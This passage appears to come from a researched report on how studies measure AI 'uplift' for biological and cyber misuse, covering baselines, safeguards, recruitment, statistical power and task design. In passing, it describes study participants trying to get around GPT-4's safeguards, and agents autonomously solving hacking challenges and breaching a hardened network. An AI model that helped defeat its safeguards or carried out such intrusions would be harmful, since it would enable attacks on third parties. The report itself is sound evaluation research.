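An old baseline overstates what a new model changes. If novices already succeed 13% of the time with free models, withholding a model that raises this to 17% prevents only 4 percentage points of successes, even if a study found a larger gain over a control group using a 2022 search engine. Updating the baseline for each study understates the cumulative change, which another interviewee called the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose successive models take novices from 5% to 9%, then 13%, then 17%, and each study uses the previous model as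 its control. The three success ratios are 1.8, 1.4 and 1.3. Each release looks less important than the one before, and no study reports that the success rate has more than tripled overall.

One remedy is to run three groups: one with the old internet, one with the tools people have today and one with the new model. However, splitting the same number of volunteers three ways makes each group smaller and the confidence intervals wider. Adding a group later is also hard. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model overnight, but an uplift study needs new participants, who by then will have had more practice with AI. The interviewees proposed an easier improvement, which is for the field to agree on a few standard sets of control tools and for researchers to state in every study which technology they treat the AI as replacing.

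### What the AI group receives

Access to "AI" means access to a particular set of models, settings, instructions and tools, and the models vary between studies. Anthropic gave its participants only Claude, as a developer would when testing its own product. Hong and colleagues allowed all the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues offered a similar range plus Google's Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources (limited to one request an hour). Participants with several models can check one against another, as a real attacker could, but then nobody can tell how much any one developer's models contributed to the result. Testing only Claude doesn't fully solve this problem. If the control group has no LLM, the measured uplift includes all the help that a rival's chatbot would have provided just as well.

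Safeguards can change the treatment more than the choice of model does. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, a model refused to answer half of the AI users at some point. Of those people, 40% (a fifth of all AI users) needed three or more follow-ups, and the delays made them less efficient. Zhang and colleagues also left the safeguards on, but 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Anthropic removed the safeguards for its planning trials. Hong and colleagues had the safety classifiers switched off. These classifiers are filters that monitor a conversation separately from the model, so with them off, the model may still refuse requests because of its training.

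A trial with safeguards on estimates what an ordinary customer could get from the product, while one with safeguards removed estimates what the model could contribute if someone defeated its protections or stole it. The difference between these estimates is the effect of the safeguards, and measuring it would require testing both versions in the same trial. Anthropic now sells a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, so the uplift from that model has at least two values.

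Uplift estimates also depend on training and on who receives it. Hong and colleagues gave every participant a four-hour introduction to LLMs before assigning the groups. The training was of little use to the control group in the laboratory, but because everyone received it, the two groups differed only in access to LLMs. If only the AI group had taken the course, the estimate would have combined the effect of the AI with the effect of the training.

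Models can also change during a study. Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 for the last 12 of their 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Zhang and colleagues made Claude Opus 4 available when it came out halfway through their data collection. Only 11% of participants used it, and it made no significant difference to the results. These researchers knew what had changed, but developers also alter models without announcing it. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model with the same name had begun to refuse more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available.

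If a model update reaches the whole AI group at once, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the uplift figure describes a changing product instead of one model. If the update reaches some participants before others, people who were supposed to receive the same treatment receive different ones. Both problems are less likely in short studies. Developers could remove most of the risk by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a trial.

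Finally, the AI group knows that it has AI. A drug trial can give the control group a sugar pill, but as Zhang and colleagues observe, there is no placebo for an LLM. Participants may try harder, or give up sooner, because of what they expect from the LLM. In the laboratory trial, the people without LLMs became more convinced over the weeks that LLMs would have helped them, while the people with LLMs became less convinced that LLMs helped. Blind grading, which Hong and colleagues used, stops the graders' expectations from affecting the result, but the participants' expectations can still affect it.

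### Why people with AI can score below the AI alone

Even with a good model and no refusals, people using an LLM often do worse than the LLM would alone. This happened to the novices who took the molecular biology test in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A novice who had pasted each question into the model and copied out its answer would have done better than the average novice in the study.

In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. The heaviest users did no better at growing cells than the lightest. On a task that required planning, the models often gave wrong details, and novices lacked the background to notice. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the control group but was about as likely to ask for the right ones. To benefit from a model, a person has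 to know what to ask, recognise a good answer and trust it, and can fail at any of these.

The same model can produce different uplift figures depending on how much of the work people give it. Suppose an AI solves 50% of a set of problems and novices solve 5% without it. If the novices use the AI's answer on four problems out of ten and work out their own answers to the rest, they will score (0.4 × 50%) + (0.6 × 5%), or 23%, an uplift of 18 percentage points. If they use the AI's answer on every problem, the uplift is 45 points.

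An uplift figure depends on both the people and the AI, so it can rise without a new model if users learn to delegate. For questions with a written answer, the AI's score alone is a better guide to what a user could soon achieve than the score of novices using it. This doesn't always hold, because the AI alone may refuse questions that a patient user could get it to answer. Zhang and colleagues counted refusals as zero when they scored models alone on the long virology tasks. Laboratory studies have no AI-alone score, because a chatbot can't do the physical work.

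### RAND's test of AI agents

Computer attacks have no such physical limit, and RAND has tested what happens when the AI does nearly everything. In its human trial, participants used the models as chatbots, and hardly anyone completed the harder challenges with or without them. In a follow-up from June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Claude Code can write and run programs, check the results and try again, whereas a chatbot gives advice that the user must carry out.

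The challenges were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the attacker must break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and stepped in only to deal with frozen processes.

The difference between the two RAND studies' results cannot be attributed to newer models alone. The later study also used an agent with tools that the chatbots lacked, and RAND's researchers operated it instead of novices. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is very likely right, given how little the researchers contributed, but it is an inference because no novices took part. Some would struggle with the installation, though the team points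 out that a chatbot can help with that too.

Contamination also occurred when one model found and used the progress another model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a finding about real attacks, where attackers may still be able to get into a half-repaired system. Tests of agents therefore need a fresh copy of the target for each attempt, or the second agent will seem faster than it is.

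The exercises had no defenders, and the team wants future tests to include people who can detect and counter an attack. The targets have since become harder in at least one respect. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that two OpenAI models, working autonomously, broke into a simulated company network that the UK AI Security Institute had hardened and built without a planted attack route.

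A case like this still meets the formal definition of "uplift", because a novice who has the agent can complete an attack that the same novice would almost certainly fail to complete without it. But the uplift figure is less informative than it used to be. If the agent always succeeds, the percentage-point difference is 100 minus the control rate, and the success ratio is 1 divided by the control rate. The ratio is 20 if 5% of the control group succeed, 100 if 1% do, and undefined if none do. The difference between a twentyfold and a hundredfold uplift would then reflect how hard people find the two tasks, not which AI is more capable.

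The word also suggests that a person's skills have improved, but the novice in this example has not become a better hacker. The person may still matter in other ways. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction when people brought more expertise. A capture-the-flag exercise does not show this contribution because the organisers have already chosen the target and defined success. In a real attack, someone has to choose a worthwhile target and know what to do with the access.

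If an agent can finish a task alone, researchers can learn from an afternoon of testing it what a large trial comparing novices with and without AI would take much longer to show. They still need human participants to measure the control group's success rate, and to find out whether novices can start the agent, get past its safeguards and give it a sensible goal.

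## Who takes part, and how many

Researchers who study misuse mostly recruit people they call novices, a word they have applied to film graduates, biology undergraduates and staff at a nuclear weapons laboratory. These groups would succeed at different rates without AI and would use it differently, so the same model can produce a different uplift in each. A trial with few participants can also easily miss a real effect or exaggerate one.

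### What counts as a novice

Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. This excluded trained technicians but not people who had studied the theory. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences.

Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups of novices. The ten people who answered the written questions had mostly studied subjects such as English, film and psychology, though two had studied computing. The 47 who did the coding tasks had science and programming backgrounds. Some people in each group had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts for them. Because the groups did different tasks, nobody can tell whether the programmers gain more from LLMs than the other group does. The programmers had the largest gain in the study (a mean score of 0.78 with LLMs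 and 0.17 without, on one coding task), but they also did the only set of tasks on which people with LLMs scored lower than people without them (0.53 against 0.58).

For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, all employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The researchers recommend that uplift studies record participants' demographics in detail, but they published none for their own participants.

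Gupta and colleagues limited how much scientific training participants could have for each kind of weapon in the Amazon trial. For the biology part, participants needed at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics, but could not have finished a degree in the life sciences. A course in nutrition or ecology did not count. The nuclear part had no minimum and allowed at most two courses in nuclear science. The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants.

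| Study | Who qualified | People without and with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | At most two weeks of hands-on laboratory work | 76 and 77 |
| Zhang and colleagues, written questions | Biology novices from outside science and engineering | 10, who alternated |
| Zhang and colleagues, coding tasks | Biology novices with a science background and Python | About 15 per task in all |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | No experience in a biology laboratory | 5 and 5 |
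| Gupta and colleagues, biology part | A relevant college course, but no finished degree | 90 and 49 |

An English graduate who never took a biology course could have joined the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues but not the biology part of Amazon's study. A student halfway through a biology degree could have joined both.

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with no training because they could not act on the model's guidance. They excluded skilled people for two reasons. The better reason is that developers' safety frameworks mostly concern people who could not pose a serious threat without the model. The other was a concern that including skilled people would mix existing ability with uplift and inflate the result. In a trial with a comparable control group, however, existing ability raises the scores of both groups and cancels out. Skilled participants would more likely shrink the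 average effect, since they have less room to improve.

### Why beginners and experts gain different amounts

Beginners have plenty of room to improve but can't easily tell good advice from bad. Experts ask more precise questions and catch more of the AI's mistakes, but would often have succeeded without it.

A simple model shows how these tendencies combine. Suppose the AI's advice is right 60% of the time, whether or not the user's own idea is right. If both are right, the user succeeds, and if both are wrong, the user fails. If only one is right, the user has to choose between them.

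| User | Control rate | Chance of choosing correctly | Rate with AI | Difference | Success ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 10% | 50% | 35% | 25 points | 3.5 |
| Partly trained | 40% | 90% | 71% | 31 points | 1.8 |
| Expert | 80% | 90% | 88% | 8 points | 1.1 |

The partly trained user gains most in percentage points, and the beginner gains most by success ratio. The beginner would reach 60% by following the AI every time, but cannot tell that the AI is more reliable than their own judgment. With different numbers, any of the three could gain most, so only an experiment can show who does.

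### Experiments that point in opposite directions

The best-known evidence that experts gain more comes from *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI recruited 50 people with biology doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Everyone did five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat, and the graders did not know which answers involved the model. GPT-4 raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students.

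Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. Researchers make this correction because testing many outcomes will probably turn up a difference in one of them by chance. OpenAI notes that the result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

The experts and students also used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The students were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, so OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts. The gap between 0.88 and 0.25 may be due as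 much to the different versions of the model as to expertise.

Aguirre and colleagues saw the opposite in RAND's cyber trial, where AI access added 18 percentage points for novices on the easiest attack chain and only 5 for technical participants. They suggest that AI may help weaker performers most ("skill-levelling"), but most of their estimates were also statistically insignificant.

A hacking competition showed both patterns. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers 1,078 teams, 120 of which used AI agents. Elite teams with AI completed challenges 312% faster, while weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it. But the AI teams' advantage in the share of challenges solved was 3.2 times overall and only 1.7 times among the best 5% of teams.

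The competition is weak evidence for either pattern because teams weren't randomly assigned to use AI. The organiser, the training company Hack The Box, also seems to have classed teams as elite or weak by their results in the same competition. If AI lifted a mediocre team into the top 5%, that team would count as elite.

Comparing the gains of two kinds of people takes many more participants than measuring an average gain. If half of a trial's participants are experts and half are beginners, each group's gain is estimated from half the data, and the difference between the two gains includes the error in both estimates. Detecting that difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average gain, if the two are the same size. In their cell culture results, Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience, LLM experience or nonverbal reasoning changed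 the effect of LLM access, but with 153 participants they could have missed a sizeable difference.

### Should researchers study beginners or trained people?

The main argument for studying beginners is that there are so many of them. Suppose there are 1,500 people without biology training for every biologist with a doctorate, and the same share of each group wants to cause mass harm. A gain of 0.01 percentage points among the untrained would then produce as many extra attacks as a gain of 15 points among the biologists.

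No trial could detect a gain of 0.01 percentage points, because it would need roughly 80,000 people in each group even if the control group always failed. If 75 beginners with AI all fail, their true success rate could still be as high as 4%. The argument from numbers therefore gives a good reason to worry about beginners, but it also implies that a trial in which they fail is not very reassuring.

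Those who prefer to study trained people argue that such people are the closest to success. Someone stuck on one step of a procedure needs much less help than someone who understands none of it. Trained people will also probably learn to exploit a new model sooner, so a developer that waits for beginners to succeed may recognise the danger late. Some past attackers had scientific training. The FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a US Army biodefence researcher, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science.

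GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes two separate risks. Coding agents can raise the "floor" by making specialised biological AI tools usable by novices, and they can raise the "ceiling" by letting experts generate and test many more designs. A trial limited to novices can measure only the first risk. Studies of trained people seem more useful for early warning, but novice trials are still needed to find out how widely a capability has spread.

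Trained people are harder to study because they are scarce and differ greatly from one another. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years in virology are both experts but would not get similar scores. One solution is a crossover trial, in which each expert does one task with the AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with the AI. This removes much of the variation between people. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, a crossover trial needs about (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate groups. When r is 0.8, it needs a tenth as many. The calculation assumes that no learning carries over between the tasks.

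### Volunteers in place of attackers

Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and their safety precautions make the volunteers even less like attackers. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. These rules were sensible because the study exposed people to dangerous information, but they excluded some of the people whose behaviour it was meant to predict.

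Gupta and colleagues tried to narrow the gap between volunteers and real attackers with role play. Each participant received a budget ($7,500 in the biology scenario) and about a page on a fictional attacker's life, radicalisation and motives. The budget can keep plans realistic by ruling out equipment the attacker couldn't afford, but role play is less likely to make a volunteer as persistent as someone who has spent months planning an attack.

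Pay is another way to motivate people. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that payment could imitate an attacker's motivation, but warn that it may attract people who care mainly about the money and that large sums can be coercive. Attendance is a rough sign of persistence. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. Among the 128 who kept attending, the AI group's advantage in cell culture was statistically significant.

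More motivated participants would not necessarily show more uplift. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in an attack chain. They think the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. A determined attacker already has the motivation, so that part of the measured gain might not apply to them. But they would also spend longer learning to get good answers out of the model.

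Volunteers' skill with AI varies too. About half of OpenAI's students used LLMs every day, while very few of the experts did. OpenAI found no effect of earlier LLM use on accuracy, but its subgroups were too small for this to be conclusive. Gupta and colleagues tried to balance their groups by LLM experience, which makes the comparison between groups fairer but doesn't make the participants typical of attackers.

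### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result if a real effect of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which still leaves a one-in-five chance of missing the effect. To compare two success rates at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where p₀ is the control rate and p₁ is the AI group's rate. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 for the significance level and 0.84 for the power. The square brackets contain the chance variation in the two groups. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group.

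| Rise in success rate | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | about 2,300 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 |
| 20% to 40% | about 80 |
| 40% to 80% | about 20 |

The success ratio is 2 in every row, but the first trial would need more than 100 times as many participants as the last. Rare successes require the largest trials, and success is often rare in misuse research.

The biology and cyber trials described so far had between 5 and about 80 people per group, except for Amazon's control groups, which reached about 90 because the team pooled two sets of people who worked without the model. With 80 people per group, a trial has less than a 25% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

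When a trial this small finds a significant effect, it tends to exaggerate the effect's size. Suppose that 4 of 80 people in the control group (5%) succeed. The AI group would need about 12 successes, or 15%, for the difference to be significant on a standard test. If the AI really doubles the success rate, the trial will therefore find either no significant effect or something like a tripling, which people are more likely to quote.

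Hong and colleagues planned their sample size in advance. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power. They used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement and needs about a fifth fewer people than a two-sided test. But the tasks were much harder than they had expected from pilot tests and expert advice, and only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2.

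Counting answers instead of people can make a study look larger than it is. The ten novices who did the written tasks for Zhang and colleagues covered about 200 questions, with one or two people on each. Their answers show in fairly good detail how LLMs affected those ten, but give little indication of how much other people would differ. One participant with an unusual talent for using LLMs could raise the average on many questions.

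### What RAND's 15 teams could detect

RAND's earlier trial of biological attack planning, reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), had a similar problem. Each of the 15 teams had three members (Walsh, 2024, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). Because the members of each team wrote their plan together, about 45 people provided only 15 independent results.

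According to AI CERTs, a certification company, plans made with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on a nine-point viability scale than plans made without one, with a p-value of 0.64. If LLMs made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear 64% of the time. These two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1.2 to +0.8 points. The trial therefore could not rule out a gain of about 0.8 points, which is close to the 0.88 that OpenAI found for experts on its own ten-point scale. The two results are nearly compatible, although the studies are often contrasted.

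RAND concluded only that the existing LLMs "did not measurably change the risk". The title of a forum post about the study, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, is easier to misread as proof that the effect was zero. The post also says the team planned to make such tests more sensitive, partly by recruiting more researchers and testing more LLMs. Walsh argues that neither this study nor OpenAI's should count as conclusive, and that both are more useful as guides to designing better studies.

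### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues state that their study was too small to give statistically significant results. Ten volunteers attempted a standard genetic engineering exercise with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1. Each volunteer could make two attempts, and an expert gave brief guidance to those who got stuck.

| Measure of success | Internet only | With ChatGPT | Success ratio |
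|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.5 |

Someone could report this result as a threefold uplift or a 1.3-fold uplift, and neither figure would mean much. With five people per group, the difference is significant only if the AI group has at least four more successes than the control group. The expert help may also have narrowed the gap by helping people in the control group who would otherwise have failed.

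The team argues that uplift researchers should replace formal hypothesis tests with detailed description, because people and circumstances vary too much. Their observations support the value of watching people work. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. A large trial that recorded only passes and failures would not have captured this. But estimating the size of the uplift still requires statistical power, which description can't provide, and the more people vary, the more participants a study needs.

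They also suggest a rule of thumb that the AI group should have at least as many people as one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up on the AI after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. They say this is enough to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time, but 100 people give only a 63% chance of seeing such an event at least once. A 95% chance takes about 300 people. Researchers would also need a control group of similar size before they could credit the AI with that single success.

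## Which tasks stand in for the real attack

Researchers can't ask volunteers to carry out an attack, so they choose tasks that seem to need the same abilities. Two biology trials published in February 2026 used very different tasks to compare novices who had the leading AI models of 2025 with novices who had only the internet. Zhang and colleagues gave their novices problems to solve on a computer and reported that those with AI were about three and a half times as accurate, an odds ratio of 4.16. Hong and colleagues gave theirs eight weeks of laboratory work and found no significant gain on the main outcome.

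The two headlines look contradictory, but they describe different tasks. Each study also contains results that point the other way from its headline.

### Eight sets of problems on a computer

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks. In three, participants had to pick every correct statement from a list. These covered troubleshooting virology experiments, handling human pathogens and basic molecular biology methods. LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions about papers, figures and DNA sequences, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard academic ones. World Class Biology requires short written answers to research problems. The last two sets went to the participants who could program. One had three coding tasks, including one with simulated laboratory equipment, and the other was a long virology design exercise.

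The abstract mentions up to 13 hours of work, but only the long virology exercise had that limit. Four of the eight sets, with 168 of the roughly 200 questions, allowed 90 minutes per question. The paper gives both groups' mean scores in its text for four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 1.5 hours | 0.051 | 0.277 | 23 points | 5.4 |
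| One coding task | 5 hours | 0.167 | 0.778 | 61 points | 4.7 |
| Human pathogens | 1.5 hours | 0.104 | 0.413 | 31 points | 4.0 |
| Long virology exercise | 13 hours | 0.582 | 0.534 | −5 points | 0.9 |

A team could have reported a fivefold uplift by running only the first of these, or no uplift by running only the last. Results also varied among the three coding tasks. The AI group did significantly better on two of them, and nobody in either group scored at all on the other.

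Which task shows the largest gain also depends on whether the gain is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues call the roughly fourfold gain on human pathogens the most extreme case. That gain is larger than the virology gain in percentage points, but their virology scores give a higher ratio, 5.4. Scale Labs writes that the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, which fits the coding task but not the 13-hour exercise, where the AI group did slightly worse.

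An overall figure also depends on how many tasks of each kind the researchers include. If the four tasks in the table count equally, the average score rises from 0.23 to 0.50, a ratio of 2.2. If each question counts equally, the 60 virology questions and 40 pathogen questions far outweigh the two long tasks, and the ratio is 4.3. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model instead of either average. Neither weighting is wrong, but no attack involves 60 times as much troubleshooting as design, so there is no obvious reason to prefer one.

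### When researchers hand over the key paper

Zhang and colleagues think that giving participants the paper the long virology exercise was based on reduced the uplift. Both groups had two hours to study the paper before working through the exercise's six parts in order.

A simple model shows how much that could matter. Suppose that people without the paper score zero, and that people with it score what the participants actually scored, 0.582 without AI and 0.534 with it. Suppose also that one in four people in the control group would have found the paper if they had had to look for it, compared with three in four in the AI group. The average scores would then have been 0.15 for the control group and 0.40 for the AI group. The ratio of the AI group's score to the control group's would have been 2.8 instead of 0.9, with the same people, AI and exercise.

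The figures of one in four and three in four are invented, but some evidence supports the explanation. The control group's score of 0.582 is far above its score on any other task in the table, as expected if the paper contained much of what people needed. One control participant wrote that an LLM seemed less necessary on this task than on others because there was little information to look up. LLMs working alone were not given the paper but consistently found suitable literature themselves.

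Chance is another possible explanation. Only about 15 people did the exercise, and the difference between the groups was not significant. The AI group did better on one of the six parts and the control group on three. Giving people the paper can explain why the AI's advantage disappeared, but not why the AI didn't help them understand it.

Whether the researchers should have handed over the paper depends on the attacker they had in mind. Giving it to every participant saves time and changes little if a novice with a search engine would find it anyway. But if most novices would not, the exercise leaves out the part of the work where AI helps most.

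### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial, compares relying on written tests to judging drivers by how well they have memorised the manual. The trial's 153 novices came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve, but they had to find a method themselves, work out what the equipment did and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

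There were five tasks. The first, a warm-up, was measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The next three were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. Together, these three formed the "core sequence", which stands in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The fifth was measuring an amount of RNA.

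Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main outcome would be completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed all three, as did five of the 76 in the control group. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's is 0.79, but the confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18.

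The same trial supports many other figures:

| What counts as success | Without AI | With AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Molecular cloning, partial success | 23.7% | 28.6% | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) |
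| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Measuring RNA, partial success | 9.2% | 18.2% | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) |

Every interval in the table includes 1, so none of these results is significant. For molecular cloning, the direction of the apparent effect depends on how success is defined. AI appears to hinder people if success means two flawless products, and to help them if one product with a few errors is enough.

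Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combines all five tasks, so that results on each inform the estimates for the others. The model estimates a success ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. (The main result's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) They added this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they chose beforehand, though it uses much more of the evidence.

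For the core sequence, the model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That estimate puts the AI group ahead, although a direct count of completions in the same trial puts it behind, at 5% against 7%. Active Site's summary gives these raw rates next to a best estimate of "between 0.69x and 2.4x", which is the model's interval and much narrower than the one around the raw ratio.

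### Progress on 21 of 22 steps

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21, all except the last step of molecular cloning. (Active Site's summary counts 16 of 17.)

This is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because the steps aren't independent. If AI made no difference and each step were a separate coin toss, one group would lead on at least 21 of 22 about once in 90,000 trials. But nobody reaches the fourth step of a task without passing the third, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead even if AI does nothing after that. The 22 steps are closer to four comparisons, one for each task, and even those aren't fully independent because the same people took part in all four.

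Some early steps also require very little. The first step of every task is reporting that one has begun, and the second step of three tasks is requesting materials, even the wrong ones. An LLM can easily get someone that far. The trial's estimates for individual tasks are less certain, with probabilities between 81% and 96% that AI helped people get further.

Early progress still matters, because someone who fails at the fourth step of a task may succeed with a few more months, while someone who never started will not. But "ahead on 21 of 22 steps" and "no more likely to finish" both describe this trial, and quoting only one is misleading.

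### Counting everyone or only regular attenders

The 128 regular attenders, most of whom qualified by coming to at least 35 of the 39 sessions, happened to split evenly between the AI and control groups. Among them, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the control group succeeded at cell culture.

| Cell culture | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 42 of 76 | 53 of 77 | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
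| Regular attenders | 40 of 64 | 51 of 64 | 17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The difference becomes significant when the other 25 people are left out. It would be easy to conclude that AI helps people who persist more than it helps people in general, but the ratio has hardly changed. Nearly all of those 25 failed at cell culture, so removing them raises the success rate in both groups. If a share d of each group drops out and all the dropouts fail, then

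rate among all participants = (1 − d) × rate among regular attenders

in both groups. The (1 − d) cancels out of the ratio but shrinks the difference. Here d is about 16%, which would turn a difference of 17.2 points into 14.4, close to the actual 13.6.

Statisticians call the count of everybody an intention-to-treat analysis, and usually make it the main one because it compares the groups as they were randomly assigned. A per-protocol analysis counts only regular attenders, and AI may have influenced who kept attending. If chatbots kept discouraged novices coming back, for example, the AI group's regular attenders would include more weak participants, and the comparison would understate the benefit. In this trial, the per-protocol analysis left out 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the control group. That gives little sign of such an effect, although the kinds of people left out could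 still differ between the groups.

The first analysis estimates the effect of offering AI to novices, some of whom will give up, and the second tries to estimate its effect on those who keep going. A determined attacker is more like the novices who keep going. However, the significant result came from one of several tests, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, arguing that each task reflects a separate skill. The simplest correction, multiplying the p-value by four, the number of tasks after the warm-up, would raise it from 0.025 to 0.10.

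### Knowledge and manual skill

The usual explanation for the two headlines is that LLMs have plenty of the knowledge that written tasks test but can't supply the manual skill that laboratory work also needs. *From Protocol to Pipette* gives this explanation and concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones.

An LLM can directly produce the answer to a written task, because the answer is text. In the computer study, about 80% of the participants with LLMs asked them for a direct answer at least once. In a laboratory, someone also has to carry out the correct instruction without contaminating the cells. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because a video shows how a careful person does the work.

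Participants given written questions also have less to work out, because an expert has already noticed a problem, described it in the right terms and, in most of these sets, listed the possible answers. A novice at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong before asking about it. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is one reason LLMs' scores on expert-written questions may overstate their usefulness to beginners.

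But the results for individual tasks don't divide neatly between mental and manual work. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that AI would raise success by 27 percentage points in molecular cloning and by only 5 in cell culture. Instead, success with AI was 13.6 points higher in cell culture and 2.8 points lower in molecular cloning. Cell culture depends on careful technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, and people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group succeeded at it. Molecular cloning also requires manual work, but much of the difficulty lay in choosing the right pieces of DNA and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about those choices.

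So AI seems to have helped most with a hands-on task that has a standard procedure, and least with one that required an exact design. The models' errors were errors of knowledge, which better models could correct even if the user's manual skill didn't improve. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI systems specialised in biology make significantly fewer mistakes in analysing DNA sequences.

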